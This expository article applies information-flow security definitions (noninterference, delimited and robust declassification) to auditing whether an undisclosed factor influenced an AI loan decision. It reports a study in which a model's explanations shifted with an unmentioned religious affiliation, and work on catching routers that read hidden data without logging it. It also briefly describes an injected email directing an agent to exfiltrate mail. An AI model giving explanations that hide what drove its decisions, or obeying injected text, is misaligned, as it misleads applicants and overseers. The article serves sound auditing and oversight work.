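# Formal information-flow definitions of when a concealed factor influences an AI decision

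## The question and the concepts it needs

Information-flow security is the branch of computer security that studies whether an input to a system affects an output. It grew out of the demand for military computers that enforce classification levels. As Sabelfeld and Myers (2003) point out in *Language-Based Information-Flow Security*, access control determines who may open a file but doesn't limit what a program does with the contents afterwards. Researchers therefore needed a definition of data "flowing" through a computation. Under the definition used today, information flows from A to B when B depends on A. In lecture slides, Stephen Chong of Harvard University traces this definition to Cohen in 1976. It is also relevant to a newer concern, that an AI system might base a decision on something it does not disclose.

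Suppose a lender uses a language model to decide loan applications. The model reads a file on each applicant, writes a short explanation and ends with "approve" or "deny". One file contains a note, which the applicant never sees, recording that the applicant is a customer of the lender's sister company. With the note in the file, the model approves with probability 0.7. Without the note, and with everything else unchanged, the probability is 0.5. In both cases, the explanation mentions only the applicant's debt.

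The lender and the figures are fictional, but the setting is ordinary. AI tools already score borrowers and draft loan memos, often at banks that have not updated their rules, according to PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026). Crosman (2026) reports in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* that a Colorado law taking effect on January 1, 2027 will require banks to show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan. A bank can easily list every document in a file, but it is harder to find out which of them the decision depended on.

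The note is the *factor*, S. Everything else the model receives, including the rest of the file and the lender's instructions, is the *remaining inputs*, X. The *decision*, Y, is the part of the output that matters, here approve or deny. The *disclosed account* is whatever the applicant hears about how the decision was made. It can be a rule stated beforehand ("we weigh income, debts and repayment history") or an explanation given with the decision.

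### Influence and concealment are separate claims

The statement "a concealed factor influenced the decision" combines two claims. The first is that the decision Y depends on the factor S, meaning that changing S while holding X fixed changes Y, or at least its probabilities. The second is that the disclosed account does not reveal this dependence. There is *concealed influence* when both claims are true.

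Either claim can be true without the other. Suppose the explanation added that the lender favors customers of its sister company. The probabilities would still be 0.7 and 0.5, but the preference would no longer be concealed. Or suppose the model approved this applicant with probability 0.5 whether or not the note was there. The lender would still have kept the note from the applicant, which may be objectionable on other grounds, but the note would not have influenced the decision. Similarly, *An Information-Flow Perspective on Algorithmic Fairness* (Teuber and Beckert, 2023) allows a program to process race, gender or age as long as the outcome does not change with that attribute.

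In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) base a test for what they call unverbalized biases on the same two-part analysis. They use "bias" for any systematic shift in decisions, fair or unfair. They prepare two versions of each input, one that promotes a concept and one that plays it down. The concept counts as an unverbalized bias if changing the version moves decisions in one direction significantly more often than in the other, and if the model's written reasoning seldom cites the concept as a justification. Dismissing the concept as "not a factor" counts as citing it, but merely repeating it from the input does not.

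That last choice is debatable. A model might write that the sister company played no part in its decision while approving that company's customers more often. The model has verbalized the factor under Arcuschin and colleagues' definition. But denying an influence hardly reveals it, so concealed influence, as defined above, is the broader notion.

Neither claim is about intent. A clerk may have left the note in the file by accident, and the model may have learned a preference for existing customers from its training text without anyone at the lender knowing. Arcuschin and colleagues hold that the gap undermines oversight "regardless of whether the omission is due to deliberate concealment or not". Intent matters for blame, but establishing it takes other evidence.

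One of their cases resembles the fictional one. They gave Claude Sonnet 4, a model from the AI company Anthropic, two loan applications that differed only in a sentence about religious affiliation. The model approved one and rejected the other. Both explanations discussed the same debt-to-income ratio, but the model treated it as an insurmountable concern in the rejection and as outweighed by creditworthiness in the approval. So an explanation can get every financial fact right and still change with a factor it never mentions, because the explanation is also an output of the model and the factor can influence it too.

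### Where the probabilities come from

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary, which typically holds tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. In a toy example from *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), four candidate tokens score 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0, which become probabilities of 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019. The system then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, which is called *sampling*. It adds that token to the text and repeats the process.

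Under controlled numerical conditions, computing the scores is deterministic. Randomness enters with the draw, which uses a pseudo-random number generator, so fixing the generator's state, the model, the text and the computing environment makes a run repeat exactly.

The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it (*Estimating Text Temperature with Language Models*, 2026). The probability of an approval is the sum of the probabilities of all the texts that end in "approve". There are too many of these to list when each includes a paragraph of explanation, so in practice an auditor runs the same file many times and counts the approvals.

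A model's *output distribution* for a given input is the set of probabilities it assigns to its possible outputs. It depends on the sampling settings as well as the model. The most familiar setting is temperature, which divides all the token scores before softmax. A low temperature concentrates probability on the top-scoring token, and a high one spreads it out. As temperature approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding, which always picks the top-scoring token and so involves no randomness.

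Temperature can substantially change the apparent size of an influence. Suppose the model answers with one token, either "approve" or "deny", and the approval probabilities at temperature 1 are 0.7 and 0.5. They become 0.84 and 0.5 at temperature 0.5, and 0.60 and 0.5 at temperature 2. The same note changes the approval probability by 34 percentage points at the lower temperature and 10 at the higher one, so a figure for its influence means little unless the settings are reported with it.

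A *channel* collects output distributions into a table, with a row for each input and a column for each output. *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow* (2025) gives the definition for secret inputs and public outputs: each cell holds the probability of that output given that input. For the one applicant in the example, the channel from the note to the decision is small:

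| File | Approve | Deny |
|---|---|---|
| With the note | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Without the note | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Here, the concealed factor influences the decision exactly when the two rows differ. Another applicant has a different X and therefore a different table, and the rows might be identical for someone with spotless finances.

Nothing in the table depends on how the model works internally. In *Quantification of Integrity*, Clarkson and Schneider describe their theory in terms of programs but note that it requires only inputs, outputs and a way to derive output distributions from input distributions. A language model with fixed settings meets these requirements.

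A single approval, however, is very weak evidence, since approval is likely under either row. Sabelfeld and Myers call leaks of this kind probabilistic channels, which carry information by changing the probabilities of what an observer sees. They consider such channels dangerous when an attacker can run the computation repeatedly. An auditor can use repeated runs just as effectively to detect the leak.

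### Changing the note and nothing else

The lender's records would not be enough to fill in that table. If the sister company sells investment accounts to wealthy people, its customers will be approved more often on their incomes alone, so their higher approval rate would not show that the note has any effect. Filling in the table requires an *intervention*, which means setting an input to a chosen value while holding the others fixed.

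*A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments* (Tschantz, Datta and colleagues, 2014) takes its formal definition of an effect from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. In a model of the system, one replaces whatever normally determines a variable with a constant. The variable has an effect on the output if two such constants lead to different output distributions while the other inputs stay fixed. It does not matter who or what sets the variable. Older philosophical theories tied causation to free human action, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* argues that free action is an inadequate basis for a theory of causation and uses interventions instead.

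Their example is a drug trial on mice. Each mouse either gets the drug or does not, so nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. A loan file is easier to test, because an auditor with access to the model can submit it a thousand times with the note and a thousand times without, provided the system keeps no memory of earlier runs.

### One formalism for secrets and for untrusted data

Security researchers label protected data *high* and data that an observer may see *low*. The basic requirement is that changing the high inputs must not change the low outputs. In the loan example, the note is high, while the decision and the rest of the file are low. Teuber and Beckert also use small loan programs as examples, and they label group membership high and the credit score and the decision low.

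The labels serve two purposes. *Confidentiality* requires that secrets not reach public outputs, and *integrity* requires that untrusted inputs not influence trusted outputs. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) expresses these as two questions, "who may observe this data?" and "what sources influenced this data?" *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives an example where both matter. A user asks an AI agent to summarize some emails, and one contains an instruction to send the user's mail to an attacker. If the agent obeys, it violates integrity because untrusted text influenced its action, and confidentiality because private text reached an outsider.

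The two requirements are mathematically the same. In *Information Integrity Policies*, Li, Mao and Zdancewic use the same formula for secret and public data as for tainted and untainted data. Clarkson and Schneider find that the amount of contamination by untrusted data has the same definition as the amount of secret information leaked, with the security levels reversed. This reversal makes the vocabulary confusing. "High integrity" data is trusted, so an untrustworthy note has low integrity even though it takes the secret's place in the formula. It is safer to read "high" as "the input that must not have an effect" and to apply it to the note in both cases.

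The note fits both readings. In terms of confidentiality, the note is a secret that the decision partly reveals. If half of all otherwise identical files carry the note and the applicant knows the table above, an approval raises the chance that this applicant's file had the note from 50 percent to 58 percent. In terms of integrity, the note comes from a source that should not influence a credit decision, and it raised the chance of approval by 20 percentage points.

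The integrity reading seems closer to what an applicant would complain about. The leak is slight, and a larger one would leave the applicant better informed. If the lender published every such note, no secret would remain, but the notes would still influence decisions. The confidentiality reading still matters because most of the mathematics began there. Clarkson and Schneider observed that researchers had measured leakage for over twenty years but had paid little attention to measuring corruption, and they adapted leakage measures to measure contamination.

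Integrity also has a wider everyday meaning, which the shared formula leaves out. Sabelfeld and Myers note that a system can damage integrity on its own by computing incorrectly. For example, a model that adds up an applicant's debts wrongly makes a bad decision without any concealed factor. The formula also doesn't settle which inputs deserve protection. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) says an agent's decision should depend only on the "task-relevant content" of untrusted data, but before any test can begin, someone has to make a judgment about lending, such as whether being a customer of a sister company is relevant to a loan.

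### Three kinds of definition, and what counts as evidence

A system satisfies *noninterference* if changing the factor alone never changes the output or, for a system that samples, the output's distribution. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, stresses that this definition states a policy without specifying a mechanism, which is why it makes sense for a neural network. *Declassification* explicitly permits some information about a protected input to affect the output, as when a lender announces that it favors its sister company's customers. *Quantitative information flow* measures how much an output reveals about an input, often in bits.

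Security researchers already propose these tools for AI agents, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) discusses both declassification and quantitative labels. Their thresholds may not transfer, though. Costa and colleagues suggest that a policy might let an agent act on a yes-or-no answer drawn from untrusted text, because that limits the text's influence to one bit. The same limit would offer no protection in the loan case, because the entire decision is one bit.

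All of these definitions compare what a system does under different values of the factor, so any method that supports this comparison can provide evidence. When the decision rule is ordinary code, proof is possible. Teuber and Beckert report that the theorem prover KeY can prove, for one of their loan programs, that group membership makes no difference for any applicant. For a language model, the usual evidence is experimental. Researchers run files with and without the factor and compare the decision counts, which leaves some statistical error and some doubt about files that nobody ran. Those with access to the model's internal computations may also measure or alter the factor's traces there.

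All of that evidence concerns the factor's influence on the decision. Checking whether the disclosed account reveals that influence requires reading the account and judging what it conveys. Arcuschin and colleagues use another language model to do this.

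## Noninterference as a definition of influence

In computer security, influence is defined through its absence, which is called noninterference. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, considered a computer with many users, some of whom must not affect what others see. Under their definition, one group does not interfere with another if what it does with certain commands "has no effect on what the second group of users can see".

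They made this precise with a simple model of a computer. The machine starts in a fixed state, each command may change the state, and what a user sees depends on the current state. To find out whether Alice interferes with Bob, take any sequence of commands, delete the ones Alice issued, and run both versions from the start. If Bob sees the same thing at the end of both, for every possible sequence, Alice does not interfere with Bob. With w for the sequence and purge(w) for what remains after the deletion, the condition is:

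out(w, Bob) = out(purge(w), Bob) for every w

In one of their examples, the commands create, edit and delete a certain file. If Alice's use of these commands does not interfere with Bob, and the file did not exist at the start, Bob will always get the answer that there is no such file, whatever Alice has done.

Rushby describes the comparison as an experiment in which Bob issues a command and looks at the result to learn something about the earlier commands. The system is secure if no such experiment lets him distinguish the full sequence from the purged one. Goguen and Meseguer meant their approach to cover "entirely manual systems" too, so it would apply to a loan office with clerks and paper files as well as to a language model.

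### The input-output form

A loan model reads one file and makes one decision, so sequences of commands are unnecessary. Let P(s, x) be the output when the factor S has the value s and the remaining inputs X have the value x. Noninterference is then the condition:

for all s₁, s₂ and all x, P(s₁, x) = P(s₂, x)

Current research still uses noninterference as a working definition. *WANILLA* (Scherer, Blaabjerg and colleagues, 2025) uses it to check programs in WebAssembly, a format for compiled code that runs in web browsers and elsewhere. One of its examples is a board game that doesn't reject negative coordinates, so a player's move can overwrite trusted text elsewhere in memory. The move is the factor, and the text should not depend on it.

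The input-output form agrees with the deletion test if "no note" counts as one of the values of S. If every possible note gives the same output as no note, then all notes give the same output. But an auditor who compares only "customer of the sister company" with an empty field has tested just one pair of values. A note that the applicant once closed an account at the sister company might still change the decision.

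Negating the condition gives the definition of influence. The factor influences the output if there are values s₁ and s₂ and some x for which

P(s₁, x) ≠ P(s₂, x)

Suppose the lender replaces its language model with a fixed rule that approves every applicant with a credit score of at least 600, or at least 580 if the file contains the note. With or without the note, an applicant with a score of 700 gets a loan and one with 500 doesn't. An applicant with a score of 590 gets a loan only if the file contains the note. One such applicant is enough to show that the note influences the rule's output, even if hardly anyone scores between 580 and 600.

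So the note can influence the lender's decisions without having influenced a particular applicant's decision. The first claim requires only that the outputs differ for some x, while the second requires that they differ when x is that applicant's own file. The person with a score of 700 might object to the rule but cannot say that the note changed their result.

The definition also depends on which inputs are placed in S and which in X. Goguen and Meseguer state that their approach does not address inferring protected information from permitted information. If the file includes a bank statement showing payments to the sister company, a model could favor the company's customers because of the statement, without any influence from the note. An auditor who cares about the relationship, not just the note, has to include every trace of it in S.

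### Outputs that vary by chance

For a model that samples its answers, P(s, x) is an output distribution, and the same formula requires the two distributions to be equal. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal model of language-model agents, treats this as the standard definition of probabilistic noninterference. The running example violates noninterference because the approval probability is 0.7 with the note and 0.5 without it. To satisfy the definition, the note would have to leave the approval probability unchanged for every applicant, not just this one.

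Noninterference for the decision requires only that the decision's distribution stay the same. Tschantz and colleagues compute the distribution of the visible output by summing the probabilities of all complete outputs that share the same visible part. The wording of the explanation may therefore change with the note without violating this requirement. Exact equality is still a strict standard, and transformers, the neural networks behind most language models, generally fail it even for trivial changes to their input.

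An older and weaker definition, generalized noninterference, depends only on which outputs are possible. *Model checking of hyperproperties for high-level relational models* (2025) describes it as requiring any visible behavior to be compatible with any sequence of protected inputs. The loan model passes this test because it can approve or deny whether or not the note is present. It would also pass if the approval probabilities were 0.99 and 0.01.

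*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives an example of how comparing only the possible outputs can miss a secret's influence. A system outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, and nothing specifies how it chooses. The possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is, yet a system that always outputs the secret fits this description. Even if the three options are equally likely, the output equals the secret two times out of three. Probabilities also matter for language models, because almost any answer is possible under almost any input.

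A model can also fail to reach a decision, for instance by running out of tokens. *The LLMbda Calculus* adopts a relaxed form of noninterference that lets a protected input affect whether a program finishes, but nothing else. This exception is common in security research but seems poorly suited to loans, because an applicant whose file stalls the model gets no loan. An auditor can avoid the problem by counting "no decision" as a third outcome.

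### What a single decision and its log can show

Noninterference is a requirement on a whole set of runs, which Clarkson and Schneider call a *hyperproperty*. Whether one run is acceptable depends on what the system does in other runs. Another hyperproperty is a limit on the average response time across all runs, which no single slow response can violate. Other rules apply to each run separately. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a program that may not write to the network after reading a file, where one log showing a read followed by a write proves a violation.

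The applicant who scored 590 got a loan with the note in the file. That approval fits the lender's rule, but it also fits a rule that approves everyone above 580 and does not use the note. Running the same file again without the note can distinguish the two rules, because a denial would prove that the note influenced the decision. *Model checking of hyperproperties for high-level relational models* makes the same point about an editor who chooses between reviewers' verdicts on an article. Two runs with the same visible inputs but different choices by the editor are enough to refute noninterference.

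A pair of runs can show that a deterministic system violates noninterference, though a single run never can. Agreement between even a thousand pairs does not prove noninterference, because the next pair may disagree.

When outputs are random, two runs are no longer enough to show influence. In the running example, a run with the note and a run without it disagree with probability 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.5. If the note had no effect and both approval probabilities were 0.5, the runs would disagree just as often. Clarkson and Schneider find that a counterexample to probabilistic noninterference must include enough runs to determine the probability of some outcome under each of two inputs. For a language model, this number is finite but far too large to be practical. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible texts of 300 tokens. Auditors work from samples instead and accept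 some risk of error.

This limits what an applicant can establish from a decision letter and a log. Even if the log lists the note among the model's inputs, the applicant cannot conclude from it that the note affected the decision. The log can also be incomplete.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *CascadeLedger*, measured how much a log can miss in software that routes questions between a small language model, a verifier and a large language model. The router is supposed to base each choice only on outputs it has already obtained. The researchers planted faults, including some in which the router read hidden information, such as the correct answer, without logging it. Checks on individual logs caught 99.8 percent of the faults that left a mark in the log and none of the unlogged reads. The researchers then replayed runs with the hidden information changed but the visible inputs and the router's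 random draws fixed, and checked whether the router chose differently. With this comparison added, they caught 99.8 percent of the unlogged reads and raised no false alarms on clean runs.

The researchers planted these faults and knew which hidden fields to vary. Someone auditing a real lender might not think of the note. But the zero doesn't depend on how good the log checker was. Hu and colleagues point out that an auditor who sees only a summary of a run must reach the same verdict on any two runs with the same summary. If a system that uses the note and a system that ignores it would produce the same letter and the same log, the auditor can't tell them apart from those documents. To distinguish them, the applicant needs a rerun on the same model with the same settings and the note changed.

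### Interference is causal effect

Tschantz and colleagues prove that this definition is causal, although it does not mention causes. A system has probabilistic interference exactly when, for some fixed setting of the other inputs, the protected input has an effect on the visible output in Pearl's sense.

The proof is easiest to follow for the loan model:

1. Translate the system into a causal model, which has one equation for each variable. The equations for S and X describe how people put the file together, and may make the note more common in some kinds of file than in others. The equation for Y draws a decision from the distribution P(S, X).
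2. Intervene by replacing the equations for S and X with constants s and x. The equation for Y stays as it was, so the decision now has the distribution P(s, x). In other words, the distribution after an intervention is simply the system's own output distribution for those inputs.
3. Write out what an effect means. For some x, two constants s₁ and s₂ give different distributions of Y, so P(s₁, x) ≠ P(s₂, x). This is the definition of interference.

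The full proof also covers systems that run for many steps, in which users may react to earlier outputs. Tschantz and colleagues break the probability of a whole history into one term for each variable, given its direct causes. They then use Pearl's result that a variable's probabilities, given all its direct causes, are the same whether those causes are observed or set. Multiplying the terms together gives the probabilities of the original system.

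In the one-step case, the theorem follows almost directly from the definitions. It is useful in practice because any sound method for establishing a causal effect, including randomized experiments and significance tests, becomes a method for detecting interference. However, the same researchers prove that an outsider who cannot reset a system can never detect interference with certainty.

The theorem also requires the other inputs to stay fixed, so the result depends on where the system's boundary is drawn. Tschantz and colleagues describe a case in which Google passes a user's information to an advertiser, the advertiser changes what it sends to Google, and the user then sees different ads. The combined system of Google and the advertiser has interference, but Google alone might not. Similarly, a loan model could ignore the note but use a risk score from another program that reads it. An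 auditor who holds the risk score fixed will find no influence, but one who treats the two programs as a single system will find it, which is the result that matters to the applicant.

### Why correlation is not enough

A statistical link between the factor and the decision, found without intervening on the factor, does not show that the factor influenced the decision. *Security Models and Information Flow* (McLean, 1990) criticizes a security model called Nondeducibility for a related mistake. Under that model, information flows between two parts of a system if some value of one rules out some value of the other. McLean argues that this captures the sharing of information and not its flow, because the relation is symmetric. If you can learn something about B from A, you can also learn something about A from B, whichever of them affected the other.

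In one example, a low-level user picks a number, the system shows it to a high-level user, and the high-level user has to pick a different one. This counts as a flow in both directions under Nondeducibility, because the two numbers can never be equal. The only real flow is from the low-level user to the high-level user, which is harmless.

Accounting for the order of events does not fully solve the problem. McLean describes a system with an "audit first" rule, under which a program may write a value to a public file only after writing the same value to a secret audit file. The audit file's contents therefore come first and always predict what will appear in the public file. But they have no effect on the public file, because both files get their contents from the same request. He concludes that a security violation requires a causal dependency as well as a statistical one.

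The lender's records could be misleading in the same way. Suppose the model ignores the note and approves 80 percent of high earners and 40 percent of low earners. Three quarters of the sister company's customers are high earners, compared with one quarter of other applicants. The approval rate is then 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.7 for customers and 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.5 for everyone else. These rates are the same as in the running example, but here the note has no effect. If half of all applicants are customers, the overall approval rate would be 0.6 whether the note were added to every file or removed from every file.

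*Directed Information* (2026) describes this gap in Pearl's notation as the difference between P(Y | S = s), the distribution of Y among cases where S is s, and P(Y | do(S = s)), the distribution of Y when someone sets S to s.

McLean considers a stricter model in which the protected history must add no information about the next public value beyond what the public history already provides. This arguably handles the audit file, though he leaves open whether it would handle more elaborate cases. James Gray's original definition of probabilistic noninterference has a similar form. *Disintegration Temporal Logic for Probabilistic Hyperproperties* (2026) restates it as requiring that the probability of the next visible output, given the visible history, not change when one also conditions on the protected inputs.

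For the lender, this means comparing customers with non-customers whose files are otherwise identical. Such pairs may not exist, and Gray's condition applies only to combinations of inputs that occur with positive probability. If every file with the note also contains a statement from the sister company, and no other file does, an auditor cannot separate the effect of the note from that of the statement using the records alone. An auditor who can run the model can delete the note from one of the files and leave the statement in.

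### An influence that group statistics miss

Correlation can also be absent when there is influence. Suppose the lender's system looks at two bits. One is the factor, S, which is 1 if the file contains the note. The other, B, is 1 if the application number is even. Each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and they are independent. The system approves exactly when the bits agree:

| Note (S) | Even number (B) | Decision |
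|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | approve |
| 1 | 0 | deny |
| 0 | 1 | deny |
| 0 | 0 | approve |

Half of the applicants get a loan whether we look at those with the note or those without it, so the note and the decision have zero correlation, and knowing the decision alone reveals nothing about the note. Yet adding or removing the note reverses the decision for every applicant. This counts as influence under the definition because the application number is part of X. With B fixed at 1, the system approves with the note and denies without it.

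The case is harder if B is a coin that the system tosses internally and never records, rather than something in the file. The approval probability is then 0.5 with or without the note, so probabilistic noninterference holds. But changing the note would still have reversed the decision if the coin had landed the same way.

Clarkson and Schneider formulate perfect encryption as the requirement that the encrypted text have the same distribution whatever the original message was. For example, one bit can be encrypted by tossing a coin and flipping the bit if the coin lands heads. The result is equally likely to be 0 or 1 for either message, although for any given toss, changing the message changes the result. This is ideal for confidentiality, since an observer who does not know the toss learns nothing about the message. It is less reassuring for integrity, because a concealed factor in place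 of the message would, together with the coin, determine every decision.

Whether the note "influenced" such a decision depends on whether it makes sense to hold the coin fixed. If the system records its random draws, an auditor can treat them as part of X and apply the deterministic definition. Otherwise, a claim of influence requires a *coupling*, an assumption about how the random draws under one input correspond to those under another.

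Effects can also cancel out in cases less contrived than a rule based on application numbers. A model might treat a tie to the sister company as a sign of stability in a salaried applicant and as a conflict of interest in a business owner. If the note raises the approval rate by 20 percentage points in one group and lowers it by 20 in another of the same size, the average effect is zero. The test by Arcuschin and colleagues checks for a consistent direction, so it would miss this factor across a balanced set of files. An auditor can find it by comparing approval rates with and without the note separately for each file, or at least for each type of applicant.

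## Declassification and the line between disclosed and undisclosed influence

A password checker cannot satisfy noninterference. The stored password is the factor, and the user's guess is the remaining input. If the guess is "heron42", the checker accepts when the stored password is "heron42" and rejects otherwise, so changing only the password can change the output. Even a rejection rules out one candidate. A checker that prints the whole password also violates noninterference, so the definition does not distinguish the two programs.

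The same difficulty arises when a lender tells applicants that it considers whether they are over 60. Age then influences decisions, so noninterference fails even though the lender has concealed nothing. An applicant would want to know whether age also matters in a way the lender did not declare. Declassification, which security researchers developed for programs like the password checker, also suits this question.

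### Delimited release

Sabelfeld and Myers, in *A Model for Delimited Information Release*, let the programmer mark each expression whose value a program may reveal. Call the marked expression φ. A program satisfies *delimited release* if any two secrets that agree on φ lead to the same visible output. In the notation for the loan model, the condition is:

for all s₁, s₂ and all x, if φ(s₁, x) = φ(s₂, x), then P(s₁, x) = P(s₂, x)

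This is noninterference, but it exempts pairs of values for which φ differs. For the password checker, φ is the answer to "does the guess match?" If two passwords both differ from the guess, φ is the same for both, so the checker must respond to them identically. A checker that replies "wrong, but the first letter is right" to some wrong guesses fails the test.

The value of φ depends on the inputs as they were before the program changed anything. This blocks what Sabelfeld and Myers call a laundering attack. In their example, a program is allowed to reveal the average of some secret salaries. An attacker overwrites every salary with that of one employee, then releases the "average", which is now that employee's salary. With two employees earning 2 and 3, swapping their salaries leaves the true average at 2.5 but changes the output from 2 to 3. The program therefore violates delimited release,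 even though it outputs only an average.

### Treating a disclosed rule as a permission

Suppose the lender states in advance that the only thing about age that matters is whether the applicant is over 60. Let S be the applicant's age and φ the answer to "over 60?" If we read the disclosed rule as a permission, there is undisclosed influence exactly when there are two ages s₁ and s₂ and some x for which

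φ(s₁) = φ(s₂) but P(s₁, x) ≠ P(s₂, x)

An auditor might rerun one file with four different ages and find these approval probabilities:

| Age | Over 60? | Probability of approval |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | no | 0.7 |
| 50 | no | 0.5 |
| 65 | yes | 0.4 |
| 75 | yes | 0.4 |

The declared rule covers the drop between ages 50 and 65 but not the drop between 35 and 50, because both of those applicants are under 60. Age therefore has an undisclosed influence on this file.

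This applies delimited release to a question that Sabelfeld and Myers did not consider, and it is not an established result about disclosure. The closest published definition is probably Teuber and Beckert's restricted information flow, which has the same form but is used to define fairness. The original definition of delimited release covers only deterministic programs, but Sabelfeld and Sands restate it in *Declassification* in terms of which secrets an observer can tell apart, and they have extended that framework to probabilistic systems.

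The reading handles some awkward cases. Suppose the program that prepares files for the model records everyone over 50 as 61. The model could then follow the declared rule exactly, but the system would still treat applicants aged 45 and 55 differently. The test catches this because φ uses the real age. The reading also handles conditional rules, because φ can depend on the rest of the file. If age over 60 matters only for loans longer than 20 years, φ gives the same value for every age when the loan is shorter.

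But φ only limits which differences may affect the decision. A lender could announce that it is stricter with applicants over 60, actually be more lenient with them, and still pass the test. An auditor has to check the direction of the effect separately.

Vague rules are a bigger problem. If the lender writes "we consider your age", φ is the age itself, so no two different ages agree on φ and there is nothing left to test. "We consider all the information in your file" permits every possible influence of the file. Sabelfeld and Sands point out that permission to release a one-to-one function of a secret is permission to release the secret. If a lender discloses that it uses an "age-related risk code", and the code is different for every age, it has permitted itself to use exact ages without most applicants realizing it.

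### Who controls the permission, and where and when it applies

Sabelfeld and Sands classify declassification policies by *what* information a system releases, *who* controls the release, *where* in the system it happens and *when*. Developers still use this classification. *Agent libOS* (2026), a system for running language-model agents, ties every permission to a particular actor, recipient and piece of content, and lets the agent use each permission only once.

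Delimited release addresses only the "what" of declassification. Sabelfeld and Sands show why this can be insufficient, using the example of a policy that lets a shop reveal at most four digits of a credit card number. If the policy doesn't specify who chooses the digits, an attacker can request different ones at each purchase and eventually learn the whole number.

*Robust declassification* concerns who controls the release of information. Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic, in *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness*, require that an attacker who can change part of the system learn no more than one who only watches. One of their example programs releases a secret z if a switch x is on. The release is robust if the attacker can change neither x nor z. An attacker who controls x can decide whether the release happens, and one who controls z can have a different secret released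 instead.

Kanniwadi and Myers (2026), in *Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real-Ideal Paradigm*, give an even shorter example, p := u × s, where s is secret, p is public and u is an untrusted number that starts at zero. Someone who only watches p sees zero and learns nothing, but an attacker who sets u to 1 can read the secret. Under their definition, a program is robust if, for every attacker who interferes, some attacker who only watches could have produced the same observable behavior. They object that earlier definitions for programming languages relied on release statements marked in the code, so a program could fail them because of a statement that had no visible effect. A language model contains no such statements, so a purely behavioral definition is the natural choice.

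Suppose the lender's rule is that age over 60 counts "where the file raises a concern about the length of the loan", and the model treats a broker's comment in the file as raising that concern. A broker can then decide whose age counts. This is allowed under the disclosure reading, because the comment is part of X and the rule permits the influence whenever the comment is there. But the broker's control over the influence would violate robust declassification. Myers and colleagues found full robustness too strict for many useful systems, and also defined *qualified robustness*, which gives untrusted parties a limited say once the programmer has explicitly endorsed their input.

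The disclosure reading does not address the "where" of declassification. One lender might give its model only the answer to "over 60?", while another supplies the full date of birth and relies on the model to use only that fact. If their decisions have the same distributions, both lenders get the same verdict. One reason to prefer the first design is that a model that never receives a birth date cannot start using it after an update, but that preference needs a separate rule about how the system is built.

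The "when" matters because the lender has to commit to φ before anyone tests the system. If the lender could choose φ afterwards, it could set φ(s, x) to P(s, x), the system's own output distribution. Any two ages that agree on φ would then have the same output distribution by definition, so every system would pass. Sabelfeld and Sands also place under "when", with some hesitation, definitions that tolerate a small probability of telling two secrets apart. A tolerance ε for small effects would belong there.

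### Testing the reading against four principles

Sabelfeld and Sands also propose four principles as sanity checks for any definition of permitted release. They do not consider these principles universally necessary, but they treat a definition's failure to satisfy one as a sign of a possible vulnerability.

*Semantic consistency* requires that replacing a declassification-free part of a program with an equivalent part leave the verdict unchanged. The disclosure reading meets this requirement because it compares only output distributions, so the verdict stays the same if a lender switches to a different model that gives the same distribution for every input. Definitions that depend on how the code is written can fail. Sabelfeld and Sands describe one that permits a secret h to leave only through a function f. If f returns its input unchanged, this definition accepts a program that outputs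 f(h) and rejects one that outputs h, although the two programs do the same thing.

*Conservativity* requires the definition to reduce to noninterference when nothing is declassified. If the lender discloses nothing about age, φ has the same value for every age. Every age must then lead to the same distribution, which is noninterference.

Under *monotonicity of release*, adding a permission can never make a secure program insecure. The reading also satisfies this principle. Suppose the lender declares a second rule, that it considers whether applicants are under 25. The auditor now compares two ages only if they give the same answer under both rules, so there are fewer pairs to compare and no new way to fail. This is common sense for secrets, but for disclosure it creates an incentive to declare as much as possible, in the broadest possible terms, because declaring more can never turn a pass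 into a fail.

*Non-occlusion* requires that a permission not hide other leaks, and here delimited release fails. Sabelfeld and Sands give this program as an example:

if true then l := h × h else l := declassify(h × h)

The permission to reveal h × h is in a branch that never runs. But delimited release collects permissions from the whole program, so this one allows the leak in the branch that does run. An auditor could make the same mistake by pooling everything a lender has published. A sentence about age in the terms for retirement mortgages would then allow the use of age in credit card decisions. The disclosure reading avoids this only if φ depends on the type of loan and each disclosure applies only to the product it was about.

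A declassification policy can satisfy the other three principles (consistency, conservativity and monotonicity) and still be too weak. Sabelfeld and Sands construct a "naive release" policy that does so. It accepts a program if, for any two runs, either the runs look the same or at least one executes a release statement. Applied to lending, this policy would excuse any hidden influence as long as the lender had disclosed something.

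### A minimum as well as a maximum

All of these definitions limit what a system may reveal or use. A lender that uses a vague rule to conceal how it decides has a different failing, because it tells applicants too little. *Required Information Release* (Chong, 2012) studies systems that must release information, such as a shop's software that has to print the last four digits of a credit card on the receipt.

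This obligation is surprisingly hard to define. One of Chong's programs prints every number from 0 to 9,999 in order. The output always includes the right four digits, but it is the same for every card, so a reader learns nothing about the card. A letter that lists every document in a loan file has a similar defect, because it doesn't identify which documents influenced the decision.

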